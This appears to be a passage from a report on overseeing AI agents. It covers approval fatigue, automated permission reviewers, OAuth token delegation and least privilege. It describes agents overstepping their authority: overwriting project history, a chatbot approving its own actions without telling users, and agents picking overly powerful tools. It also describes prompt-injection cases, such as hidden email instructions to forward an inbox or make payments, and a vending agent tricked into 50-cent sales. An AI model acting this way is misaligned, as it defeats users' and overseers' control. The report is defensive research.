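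The largest body of data on agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Neither figure proves that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% deserved refusal.

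Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules in effect allowed any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

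The same experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These interruptions mostly steer the work. They also come after the agent has started, so they can't stop an email it has already sent.

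Claude also stops on its own. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops and sought approval for an action in only 11%. An agent's questions can make up for some of the doubt that human reviewers lose, but an agent misled by a hidden instruction may see no reason to ask.

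Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers read the approval prompts they saw while working on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

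The fall from 17% to 5% is the clearest evidence of fatigue in these studies. The overall rate is less certain, because the testers had no code of their own at risk and may have cared mainly about finishing, and because Anthropic published the result to justify replacing manual approval. In the browser game that Wauters described, players missed only about one threat in three, probably because they expected threats.

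*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 36 programmers each did six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

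The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. They were not typing for 62% of the time on the first group of tasks and 43% on the second. This fits the idea that unplanned friction protected people, since those who paused caught more. But the extra time may partly be a result of finding the defect, since the programmer then had to repair it.

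The programmers' alertness also seemed to fade quickly after an obvious failure. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group is very small, so this result may not hold up.

### Better prompts, and fewer of them

Most proposals for reducing approval fatigue start with requesting approval less often, and only for actions that are irreversible or affect people outside the company. This reduces the workload, but an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests that it is less clear whether people become more careful with the remaining requests.

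Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's instructions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group decided on every action and approved 40% of the seven. For a second group, a model approved eight routine actions and left the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond instructions. These participants saw fewer prompts but approved 46% of the seven. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

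Sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which is probably too short for much fatigue to build up, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from fewer prompts over a working day. Some of the excessive actions were also fairly harmless. In the group that decided on every action, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. People evidently considered an action's consequences as well as whether they had asked for it.

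An approval gate for irreversible actions also fails to stop an agent from piecing together a secret from several files it is allowed to read, because the agent can do this without deleting, buying or sending anything.

**Describing the consequence** has more direct support. Hossain and colleagues gave each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt and asked them to decide on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. The rate was 43% when the prompt added the exact details of the action, and 33% when it also added the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. It was 24% with the fourth prompt, which contained the same facts as the log but stated their combined effect in one place, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

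Most of the improvement therefore came from giving reviewers the facts at all. The final drop, from 33% to 24%, could be due to chance, and there was no improvement on violations that depended on several earlier steps, where reviewers let through 7 of 30 with both versions. Better prompts also slowed decisions, from a median of 16 seconds with the short description to 33 with the fourth version, and lowered approval of legitimate requests from 92% to 86%.

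Many current approval prompts show a command without explaining what it will do. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found such prompts in 31 of them. In 80 reports, including a few of those 31, users had switched prompts off or otherwise approved everything automatically. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can undo the action.

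**Offering a less intrusive alternative** gives the reviewer a way to object without abandoning the task. A prompt about sending customer records to an outside analysis service could also offer to process them on the company's own machines. None of the experiments covered here tested this separately. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents and only 3% of its permission requests, which suggests that people engage more when they are choosing how the work is done. But many of those rejections probably concern style or cost rather than safety.

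Even less evidence supports **a waiting period** before approval. The programmers who paused did better, but they chose to pause, and a clerk who must wait a minute before clicking "approve" may spend it on something else. A delay after approval is easier to justify. If the approved email stays in the outbox for ten minutes, the clerk can cancel it if she changes her mind, and a filter has time to inspect the attachment.

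**Requiring two people** to approve a request works well only if both read it. If two reviewers each catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and their mistakes are independent, together they catch about 25%. With the best prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, two independent reviewers would let through about 6% of unsafe requests, compared with 24% for one reviewer. They would also approve only 74% of legitimate requests, and the company would pay for twice as many reviews. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a disguised request that fools one reviewer often fools the next, and each may count on the other to be careful.

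The experiments differ in how often reviewers met a bad case, which makes their results hard to apply to an ordinary office.

| Study | Reviewers | How common bad cases were | Bad cases that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One in a session, among many prompts | 86% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Hidden defects in a third of tasks, obvious ones in another third | 61% of hidden defects |
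| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | Half of all requests | 55% with a short prompt, 24% with the best one |
| Yan | 34 adults who decided on every action | 7 of 18 actions | 40% |

Reviewers did worst where bad cases were rarest. The tasks differ too much to prove that rarity was the cause, but Hossain and colleagues also expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare. In an office where one request in a thousand is harmful, people would probably catch a smaller share of the harmful requests than the study's volunteers did, even with a well-designed prompt.

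### Handing routine cases to an automated reviewer

The most widely used answer to approval fatigue is to have a second AI model handle most approvals. Anthropic calls this auto mode in Claude Code and began making it the default in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes it as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. Reading and searching files needs no review, and neither does editing files inside the user's project, where the user can reverse the changes. Everything else, including shell commands and calls to outside services, goes to the reviewing model. That model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. It also doesn't receive the documents the agent has read, which keeps out most hidden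 instructions. A quick first check clears most actions, and the model reasons longer only about those the check flags.

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running in headless mode, with nobody to ask, it shuts down.

In Anthropic's test with 1,053 planted commands, the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%) and the human testers blocked 13.6%. The automated reviewer caught 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers caught six that it allowed. Adding a human reviewer who performed as the testers did would therefore have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. If the testers and the automated reviewer made independent mistakes, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught six, so those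 116 commands were probably harder for people as well.

The automated reviewer did somewhat worse on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, and an earlier version of the reviewer allowed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 27%. The same version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, it took a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

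Independent researchers found much higher error rates when they tested this weakness directly. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used tasks with deliberately incomplete instructions. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old files for a range of projects without saying that it should delete only the user's own. When the agents proposed actions outside the intended limits, Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of them, Alibaba's Qwen Code reviewer approved 80%, and OpenAI's Codex reviewer approved 93%.

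These results are compatible with Anthropic's 89% because the commands Anthropic planted were obviously dangerous, whereas deleting a colleague's old files looks the same as deleting one's own. In 132 of the 143 cases that Yang and colleagues recorded, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added one sentence stating whose files the agent could touch, the reviewers approved only 8% to 26% of the same actions. In 384 new runs that included the sentence, the agents proposed no actions outside the limits.

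The sentences came from the benchmark's own answers, so they were more complete than most users' instructions would be. Even then, the reviewer in Codex made some errors by approving actions it had rated as poorly authorised, because it judged the possible damage to be small.

An automated reviewer therefore seems well suited to recognising obvious danger, but it can't enforce a limit that nobody has stated. The person who set the task knows that limit, and she may help more by writing it down at the start than by answering the fiftieth approval prompt. Asking her later can even let through actions that the model had flagged. In Yan's experiment, the model referred every excessive action to a person, and people approved nearly half of them.

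Users should also be able to tell whether a person or the agent is approving an action. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" and found that it sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, without telling them. They could prevent this only by blocking the tool entirely. A company that counts such a setting as human approval would wrongly believe that a person approves every action.

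### Staged approval in Utah

A company can also begin with full human approval and relax it as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this in medicine. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, an October 2026 article in Becker's Hospital Review, the state has allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

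A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and after that only a weekly sample. Only the first stage is an approval gate. The later reviews can detect a bad prescription and help to correct it, but the patient may already have used the medication.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean record therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above about 3% after 100 patients and above about 0.6% after 500. A serious mistake that affects one patient in a thousand would have only a 10% chance of appearing among the first 100 patients and a 39% chance among the first 500. These figures assume that the physician notices every error.

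That may be good enough for acne creams, where most mistakes do limited harm, but far too weak for a drug that can kill. The short list of treatments matters as much as the stages, because it keeps the later patients similar to the earlier ones. When an office agent chooses its own steps, nothing ensures that later cases will resemble earlier ones. A hundred correct replies to customers who ask for their data are little evidence of how the agent will handle a complaint, and almost no evidence of how it will respond to an attacker's email.

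Staging is still better than how many people relax their supervision now. Claude Code's users approve more actions automatically as they gain experience, but nothing ties that change to a measured error rate. Under a staged scheme, the company decides in advance how much evidence it needs before relaxing supervision. It should also return to the first stage when the model, its tools or its tasks change, since the old record may no longer apply.

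### Essential check or false assurance

Critics say approval gates give a false sense of security. Okta argues that agents act too fast for people to oversee and that automatic rules should replace human oversight. In a sponsored article on VentureBeat, Mayank Upadhyay, security chief of the data company Snowflake, writes that people often approve technical requests they cannot judge, to keep work moving. Anthropic argues against laws requiring a person to approve every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". All three companies have a commercial interest in agents that run with fewer interruptions or in the controls that would replace approval prompts.

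Yan's results support the worry about false assurance. Participants felt similarly in control under all three arrangements, but those who wrote their own rules let through considerably more excessive actions. A company would therefore learn little about how well its staff control their agents by asking whether they feel in control.

Hardly anyone defends human approval of every action, and even Upadhyay would keep it for consequential ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Okta's objection is strongest against requiring approval for every operation and weak against requiring it only for, say, payments above £50,000, of which a company may make only a few a day. Okta notes that the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight, which many organisations take to mean that a person must sign off high-impact decisions. But the wording Okta quotes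 concerns the ability to "intervene or interrupt the system", and a stop button may satisfy that without a prompt for each action.

The evidence so far suggests that human approval is worth keeping for rare, serious actions when the reviewer sees the consequence and has time to consider it. But it is a poor reason to give an agent broader access, because volunteers let through about a quarter of unsafe requests even under favourable conditions, and tired testers let through nearly all.

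A company can measure where its own gate falls between these extremes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewers catch. The planted requests must do nothing if approved, as in Anthropic's test. If reviewers catch 30 out of 40, the estimate is 75%, give or take about 13 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a working gate from one where people approve requests without reading them. Reviewers who know that some requests are tests also have a reason to keep reading.

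## Agent identity and delegated permissions

Human reviewers miss many of the bad requests they see, so a company also has to limit what an agent can do without asking. The company can set such limits only if its systems can tell the agent apart from people and other programs.

A company can't control or trace programs separately if they share a key. Suppose three programs use the same key to a company's order system: an agent that answers customers, an agent that issues refunds, and a script that exports monthly totals. The key has to permit everything that any of them needs, so the agent that answers customers can also issue refunds. The order system records every request under one name, and if the company cancels the key after a mistake, all three programs stop. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that the order system cannot distinguish the intended agent from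 a hijacked one, because it checks only the key.

A borrowed login makes the log unclear in the same way, and it also prevents separate limits for the person and the agent. If an agent signs in as a clerk called Maria, the order system cannot allow Maria 500 searches a day and her agent 50.

If the agent instead has its own account and its requests don't identify Maria, every call runs with the agent's permissions, and the systems it calls cannot apply limits meant for individual users, according to guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. An agent that serves a whole department may be able to read every customer's orders. A trainee with access to one region's customers could then use it to see orders from other regions, which would make the agent a confused deputy. Each request to the order system therefore needs to identify both the user and the agent.

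### A token that identifies both the user and the agent

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. The program receives an access token, a short piece of data that it presents with each request. A 2020 extension, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), can put two identities in one token. When Maria asks an agent to draft a reply to a customer, the exchange works as follows:

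1. Maria signs in to the company's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. The agent's software receives a token that represents her.
2. The agent proves its own identity to the same server, for instance with a cryptographic key that belongs to the program running it.
3. The agent submits both proofs and requests access to the order system.
4. The server checks that Maria may read orders and that this agent may act for her. It then issues a new token that names both and expires within minutes.
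5. The agent presents the new token with each request. The order system verifies the server's signature, the expiry time and the permissions before it answers, and it logs both names.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "order-system",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "email-agent" },
  "scope": "orders.read addresses.read",
  "iat": 1796464800,
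  "exp": 1796465100
}
```

The "sub" (subject) entry identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and the "act" (actor) entry identifies the agent. The "aud" (audience) entry identifies the one system that should accept the token, so the payroll system would reject it. The last two numbers are the issue and expiry times, in seconds since 1970, and are five minutes apart.

RFC 8693 also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only Maria and has no "act" entry to identify the agent. A company could therefore adopt token exchange and still have logs that, as with a borrowed login, don't distinguish the agent from Maria.

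The token should permit only what Maria, the agent and the task all allow. If *P* stands for a set of permissions, the rule is

*P*(token) ⊆ *P*(Maria) ∩ *P*(agent) ∩ *P*(task).

For example, if Maria is allowed to issue refunds but the agent is not, the token should not cover refunds. The standard leaves this decision to the authorisation server, so the company has to configure the rule itself.

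Anyone who copies such a token can use it until it expires, unless the server also ties it to a cryptographic key that the agent must prove it holds. That proof shows that the right agent is calling, but a hidden instruction in a customer's email may still have misled the agent. An agent that runs overnight has no signed-in user to name in the token, so the company has to record separately who is responsible for the agent.

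### Less authority for each sub-agent

Agents often pass part of a task to other agents. Suppose the email agent asks a second agent to work out when a parcel will arrive. It exchanges its token for a narrower one:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "order-system",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": {
    "sub": "delivery-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "email-agent" }
  },
  "scope": "orders.read",
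  "iat": 1796464860,
  "exp": 1796464920
}
```

The delivery agent can read orders but not addresses, and only for one minute. The outer "act" entry identifies the agent now making requests, and the inner one records which agent delegated the work to it. Under RFC 8693, the order system must ignore the inner entry when deciding whether to grant access, so the permissions themselves have to be narrowed. If "scope" still included addresses, the delivery agent could read them even though the delegation was recorded.

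*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* shows what can happen when nobody limits an agent's authority to its task. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a payment request. The agent hands this request to a finance sub-agent without specifying that the original task was read-only. The sub-agent's credential is valid for payments, so the payment system carries out the order, with no way to detect that it came from an email rather than the user.

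A company can enforce the narrowing by configuring the authorisation server to reject any exchange that would add permissions. It can also use macaroons, a different kind of token whose holder can add restrictions, such as a time limit or a single permitted recipient, but not remove them. This lets an agent narrow a macaroon for a sub-agent without contacting the server.

Someone still has to decide which permissions the sub-agent needs. If the main agent decides after reading a malicious document, it may request too many. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that limits permissions for the whole task before the agent sees any repository text or tool output. The main agent can then propose permissions for each sub-agent, but only within that limit.

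In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) object that OAuth was not designed for long chains of agents. Each delegation requires another nested token, and a token's contents cannot change after the server issues it. They propose keeping a live record of who has delegated what to whom and checking it at every request. An employee could then let an agent read her mailbox only while it operates inside the company network, and the permission would lapse as soon as the agent left. Their evidence is formal proofs and speed tests on synthetic data, which do not show how well the method works in a real company.

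### Least privilege at five levels

A customer has asked where her parcel is, and the email agent's job is to draft a reply for Maria to send. "Read orders" is still a broad permission, because it covers every order Maria can see and the customer asked about only one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* divides least privilege into five levels, which the table applies to this agent.

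| Level | Question | Limit on the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools can the agent see? | It can search orders, search support tickets and save a draft. It has no tool for sending email or issuing refunds. |
| Current step | Does this step need the tool? | It can search support tickets only if the customer mentions an earlier complaint. |
| Arguments | Which record, recipient or amount? | It can search only for this customer's orders and address the draft only to her. |
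| Returned data | How much comes back? | It receives the parcel's status and delivery date, without card details or past purchases. |
| Onward delegation | What may it pass on? | A translation sub-agent receives the text of the draft and no access to orders. |

The easiest limit to set is which tools an agent can use, but limits on the arguments it passes to those tools provide much of the remaining protection. Without them, a hidden instruction could make the agent use a permitted tool to look up a different customer. The main criticism of OAuth in *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is that ordinary permissions lack such limits. A bank can ask a user to let an agent make transfers, but an ordinary OAuth permission does not record that the user meant $100 to Bob. A newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can include an amount and a recipient. Sharma and colleagues object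 that each call would then need its own permission, and that nobody can specify in advance an amount such as "a quarter of my Citi balance".

The returned-data level is the most relevant to the mosaic effect. In the experiments by Qiao and colleagues, removing unnecessary tools hardly helped, because the fragments the agent combined came from the necessary tools. If the order system returns only a delivery date, the agent has less to combine. But a company can trim the data this way only when it knows which fields the task needs, which is fairly easy for a parcel enquiry and hard for a complaint that could be about anything.

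### Runtime authorisation and stale permission

A valid token shows that the authorisation server granted certain permissions a few minutes ago. Runtime authorisation checks each action when the agent attempts it. Software outside the model intercepts the tool call, compares it with the rules and allows or blocks it.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common frameworks for building agents, found that the frameworks control which tools an agent has but do not by default authorise each call. The large cloud providers offer somewhat more. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, their existing controls can restrict an agent to certain categories of tools or services, but the agent's credential does not record which user's task justifies a particular call.

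It makes sense to put one check beside the agent and another inside the order system, because each has a weakness. The check beside the agent can take into account that Maria asked about one parcel, but the agent may be able to reach the order system by a route that avoids it. The check inside the order system is much harder to avoid, but it may receive only a valid token and a customer number. The first check can compare the customer number with the email Maria received, and the second can confirm that Maria is allowed to see that customer's data at all.

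A permission can also go stale, meaning it was correct when the server granted it but no longer is. Suppose Maria moves to another department at a random moment while her agent is working. If the order system relies on the token alone and the agent renews it every five minutes, the agent keeps her old permissions for another two and a half minutes on average. With an eight-hour token, it keeps them for an average of four hours. Shorter token lifetimes reduce this delay, but a token can expire halfway through a long task.

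A token may also stay valid longer than the agent needs it. Once the email agent has found the delivery date, it no longer needs the order system, but a hidden instruction in the next document it reads could still cause it to use that access. *CreepScope* (2026), which measures access left open after use, points out that authorising each call correctly is not the same as keeping privileges minimal over the whole task.

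Even a recent approval can become outdated while an action waits in a queue. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose limits depend on market conditions. The system approves an order under version 41 of the agent's authority and queues it. Before the order reaches the market, conditions worsen, the trading limit shrinks and the version number rises to 42. A program that treats the queued order as already approved would submit it. In Shajari's design, a final checkpoint rejects the order because its version number is out of date.

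The agent, its credentials and the written policy are unchanged, but the circumstances are different. Shajari observes that an employee in this position might hold back despite having formal permission. The version number can replace that restraint, but only for changes that someone has configured the system to detect. Shajari tested the design on scripted scenarios with a simulated broker, which shows that the mechanism can work but not that it prevents losses in a real market.

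### Results from tested systems

Researchers have built several systems that narrow an agent's permissions automatically, and have tested many of them on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank, a travel service, an office workspace and the messaging service Slack. The benchmark places hidden instructions in the material the agent reads. Researchers measure both how often these attacks succeed and how many of the user's tasks the agent completes, because a system that blocked everything would stop every attack but complete no tasks.

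*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments. A model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more, but conventional software checks the calls. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

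*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) changes which tools an agent can use at every step. It normally classes tools that only read data as low-risk and tools that change something as high-risk. If the agent's next step uses only low-risk tools, all low-risk tools stay available. If it uses only high-risk tools, the agent gets only the ones it needs for that step, and a second model checks each call against a summary of the task so far. If the step uses both kinds, the agent keeps the low-risk tools and has to request the high-risk ones again later. Betser and colleagues report that attacks succeeded less often than with the other systems they compared, and that the agent completed more tasks than with no defence. The agent took about 1.85 times as long and cost about twice as much to run.

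In PAuth, a design by Sharma and colleagues, each receiving system works out for itself which call the user's request implies. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account. Chase expects a transfer to Citi for a quarter of the balance Citi reports, and Citi signs that figure so that the agent cannot alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a $100 payment to Citi, but asks the user before accepting a payment of $101 or sending $100 to anyone else. On a benchmark the researchers built themselves, PAuth allowed all 100 ordinary tasks and blocked all 634 improper calls.

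PAuth assumes that the user's request is unambiguous and that every receiving system has a model that can translate it correctly. Every company involved also has to see the request, so the bank learns more about the user's plans than it does from an ordinary payment.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, isolated the effect of permissions more cleanly by recording each request a model made and replaying it unchanged under broad and narrow permissions. The models had read malicious text. Depending on the model, between 8.9% and 37.8% of decisions led to harm under broad permissions and none did under narrow ones, although the models had been misled just as often.

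| System | Test | Attack success | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent (Shi and colleagues) | AgentDojo with GPT-4o | 39.9% before, 1.0% after | Maintained, according to its developers |
| Progent (Shi and colleagues) | ASB with GPT-4o | 70.3% before, 3.9% after | Maintained, according to its developers |
| AgenTRIM (Betser and colleagues) | AgentDojo | Lowest of the systems compared | Higher than with no defence |
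| PAuth (Sharma and colleagues) | Own benchmark | None of 634 improper calls | All 100 ordinary tasks allowed |
| Narrow tokens (Hagverdiyev) | 24 AgentDojo runs | 11 of 24 before, 0 of 24 after | 5 of 24 before, 6 of 24 after |

These figures cannot be used to rank the systems, because the tests used different models and attacks. The smallest samples are also weak evidence, since zero successes in 24 attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as 12%.

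The developers also disagree about Progent. Betser and colleagues say it clearly reduces the number of completed tasks, but they took Progent's results from its developers' paper and did not run it themselves. *Bounded Agents* (2026) directly compares Progent, with hand-written rules, to a newer system. No attack succeeded against either. Under attack, Progent completed 59.7% of the banking tasks and 88.5% of the workspace tasks, while the newer system completed 58.8% and 86.7%.

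Even without a permission system, newer models resist these attacks better. *ATrust* (2026) reports that attacks on undefended agents succeeded 46.7% of the time with GPT-4o and 8.3% with the more recent Kimi-K2.5. The drop from 39.9% to 1.0% therefore overstates what Progent would add today. Narrow permissions still help. With Claude Sonnet 4, Progent reduced attack success from 6.8% to 0.5%, and a 6.8% rate would be far too high for an agent that makes payments.

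### Needs that nobody can list in advance

Least privilege is difficult mainly because an agent often discovers what it needs only while working. An office administrator does not have a list of the permissions each task requires, whereas Hagverdiyev supplied the correct ones himself. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), which runs AgentDojo agents on a high-security operating-system kernel, likewise gives each agent access only to the functions its task needs.

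Small chances of overlooking a permission add up when a task needs several. As an invented example, suppose each task needs eight permissions and the administrator has an independent 95% chance of anticipating each one. The first grant is then sufficient for only 0.95⁸, or about 66%, of tasks. On the others, the agent fails or has to ask for more permissions. The administrator can avoid these failures by granting everything the agent might need, but that restores the risk that narrow permissions were meant to remove.

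Shi and colleagues give an example in which a legitimate need and an attack look alike. A user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the agent needs permission only to find that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the agent now needs to read other emails and post to Slack. One of those emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Both requests for wider access arrive in the text of an email, and a rule that refused every such request would have stopped the agent once it had found Alice's email.

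Progent separates changes that narrow an agent's permissions from those that widen them. Conventional software can prove which kind a change is. Narrowing changes take effect at once. For instance, once the agent learns the user's Slack name, it can no longer post to anyone else. Widening changes require approval, but they made up only 6% of the changes in the AgentDojo tests.

The 1.0% attack success rate came from a setting that automatically approved all widening of the rules. This setting did better on both security and task completion than leaving the first set of rules unchanged. Refusing all widening stopped more attacks but also blocked legitimate needs. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the rules, though a clerk tired of approval prompts might not do as well as a reviewer in an experiment. She would still see far fewer prompts than if she had to approve every action.

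An agent's own model is unreliable at choosing what access a task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes research in which leading models withheld access that a task needed while granting access it did not need.

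A task may not have a single smallest set of permissions. The email agent could find a delivery date by reading either the order system or the courier's messages. Neither permission includes the other, so the company has to decide which data is more sensitive. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) studies this problem in published catalogues of permissions.

The usual advice is to give an agent little access at first and add more as it needs it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends this approach. In a guide from OpenFGA, an open-source authorisation system, agents start with no permissions and receive only those a task requires, such as permission to create a ticket in one project rather than in all of them.

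Progent and AgenTRIM both reduce failed tasks by leaving most reading unrestricted and concentrating their checks on actions that change something. This is a reasonable way to prevent theft and deletion, but it does little about the mosaic effect, so the IT-support agent that reconstructed a reorganisation would probably have passed both systems' checks.

### NIST's work on identity standards

In NIST's February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how a company can judge the sensitivity of data once an agent has combined it, and whether the user is allowed to see the combined answer. Their many other questions covered how to identify agents, delegate authority to them and record what they do.

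Booth and colleagues want to find out how existing identity standards can be applied to agents. They do not claim that those standards have failed, whereas Sharma and colleagues consider OAuth's permissions fundamentally unsuited to agents. The standards under consideration include OAuth, MCP, OpenID Connect for signing users in, SPIFFE for identifying running programs, and SCIM for creating and removing accounts. Booth and colleagues limited the first phase to agents inside organisations and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. They planned a demonstration with commercially available products, followed by a practical guide.

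NIST followed the paper with its August 2026 post on borrowed logins. In November, Galluzzo, one of the paper's authors, gave an update at an identity conference. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reported more than 600 formal responses and said the demonstration project was still planned. The project is meant to cover identification, authentication and authorisation, and its description does not mention aggregated data.

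## Limiting, recording and stopping what an agent does

An agent with its own identity and narrow permissions can still misuse the permissions it has. If Maria's email agent is allowed to write to customers, a hidden instruction can lead it to send a customer someone else's address. Containment uses controls outside the model to limit the harm a misled or mistaken agent can do.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains the reasoning for this approach. The most effective attacks now resemble the tricks fraudsters play on employees, such as a friendly email about paperwork the recipient supposedly requested. A filter that tries to recognise such an email has to detect a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore wants to limit the effect of manipulation "even if some attacks succeed".

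OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to her, so the company's software caps the refunds each customer can receive, even if she believes them. OpenAI recommends building the controls that should apply to a person in the agent's position. That is a sensible start, but controls written for people may work only because people are slow. With a cap of £50 per customer, a worker who deals with 60 customers a day can give away at most £3,000. An agent that deals with 5,000 a day can give away £250,000 under the same rule, so it also needs a daily limit on total refunds.

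### How often prompt injection succeeds

The best-known figure for these attacks, a 50% success rate, is weaker evidence than it looks. It describes one email, in an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, combined with one very broad request. The user asked ChatGPT to do deep research on the day's emails and read every source about a new-employee process. *The security assumption agentic AI just broke* says all of OpenAI's defences were active in the test, but OpenAI's own account does not mention which defences were on.

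More recent rates are much lower. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports results that OpenAI published in August for three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna. When an automated attacker typed instructions directly into the chat, about 0.05% of attempts against Sol succeeded. When the instructions were in emails, web pages or other material that an agent processed, the average success rate was 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, so these rates may already be out of date.

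A rate of 3.77% is still high for an agent that strangers can email as often as they like. If attempts succeeded independently at that rate, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of at least one success after 18 attempts and a 98% chance after 100. The attacker would have to vary the emails, because identical ones would tend to fail together.

The same automated attacker manipulated Vendy, an agent that runs a vending machine in an OpenAI office. Vendy lowered its prices, offered an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order. A minimum price in the payment software would have blocked the 50-cent sale, no matter how thoroughly the attacker had misled the agent.

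Better models may reduce the need for such limits. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would, though using one will not always be feasible or affordable. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026), however, cites recent work arguing that agents may always fall for some injections, and concludes that protection has to come from what the surrounding system authorises.

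### Separating reading from acting

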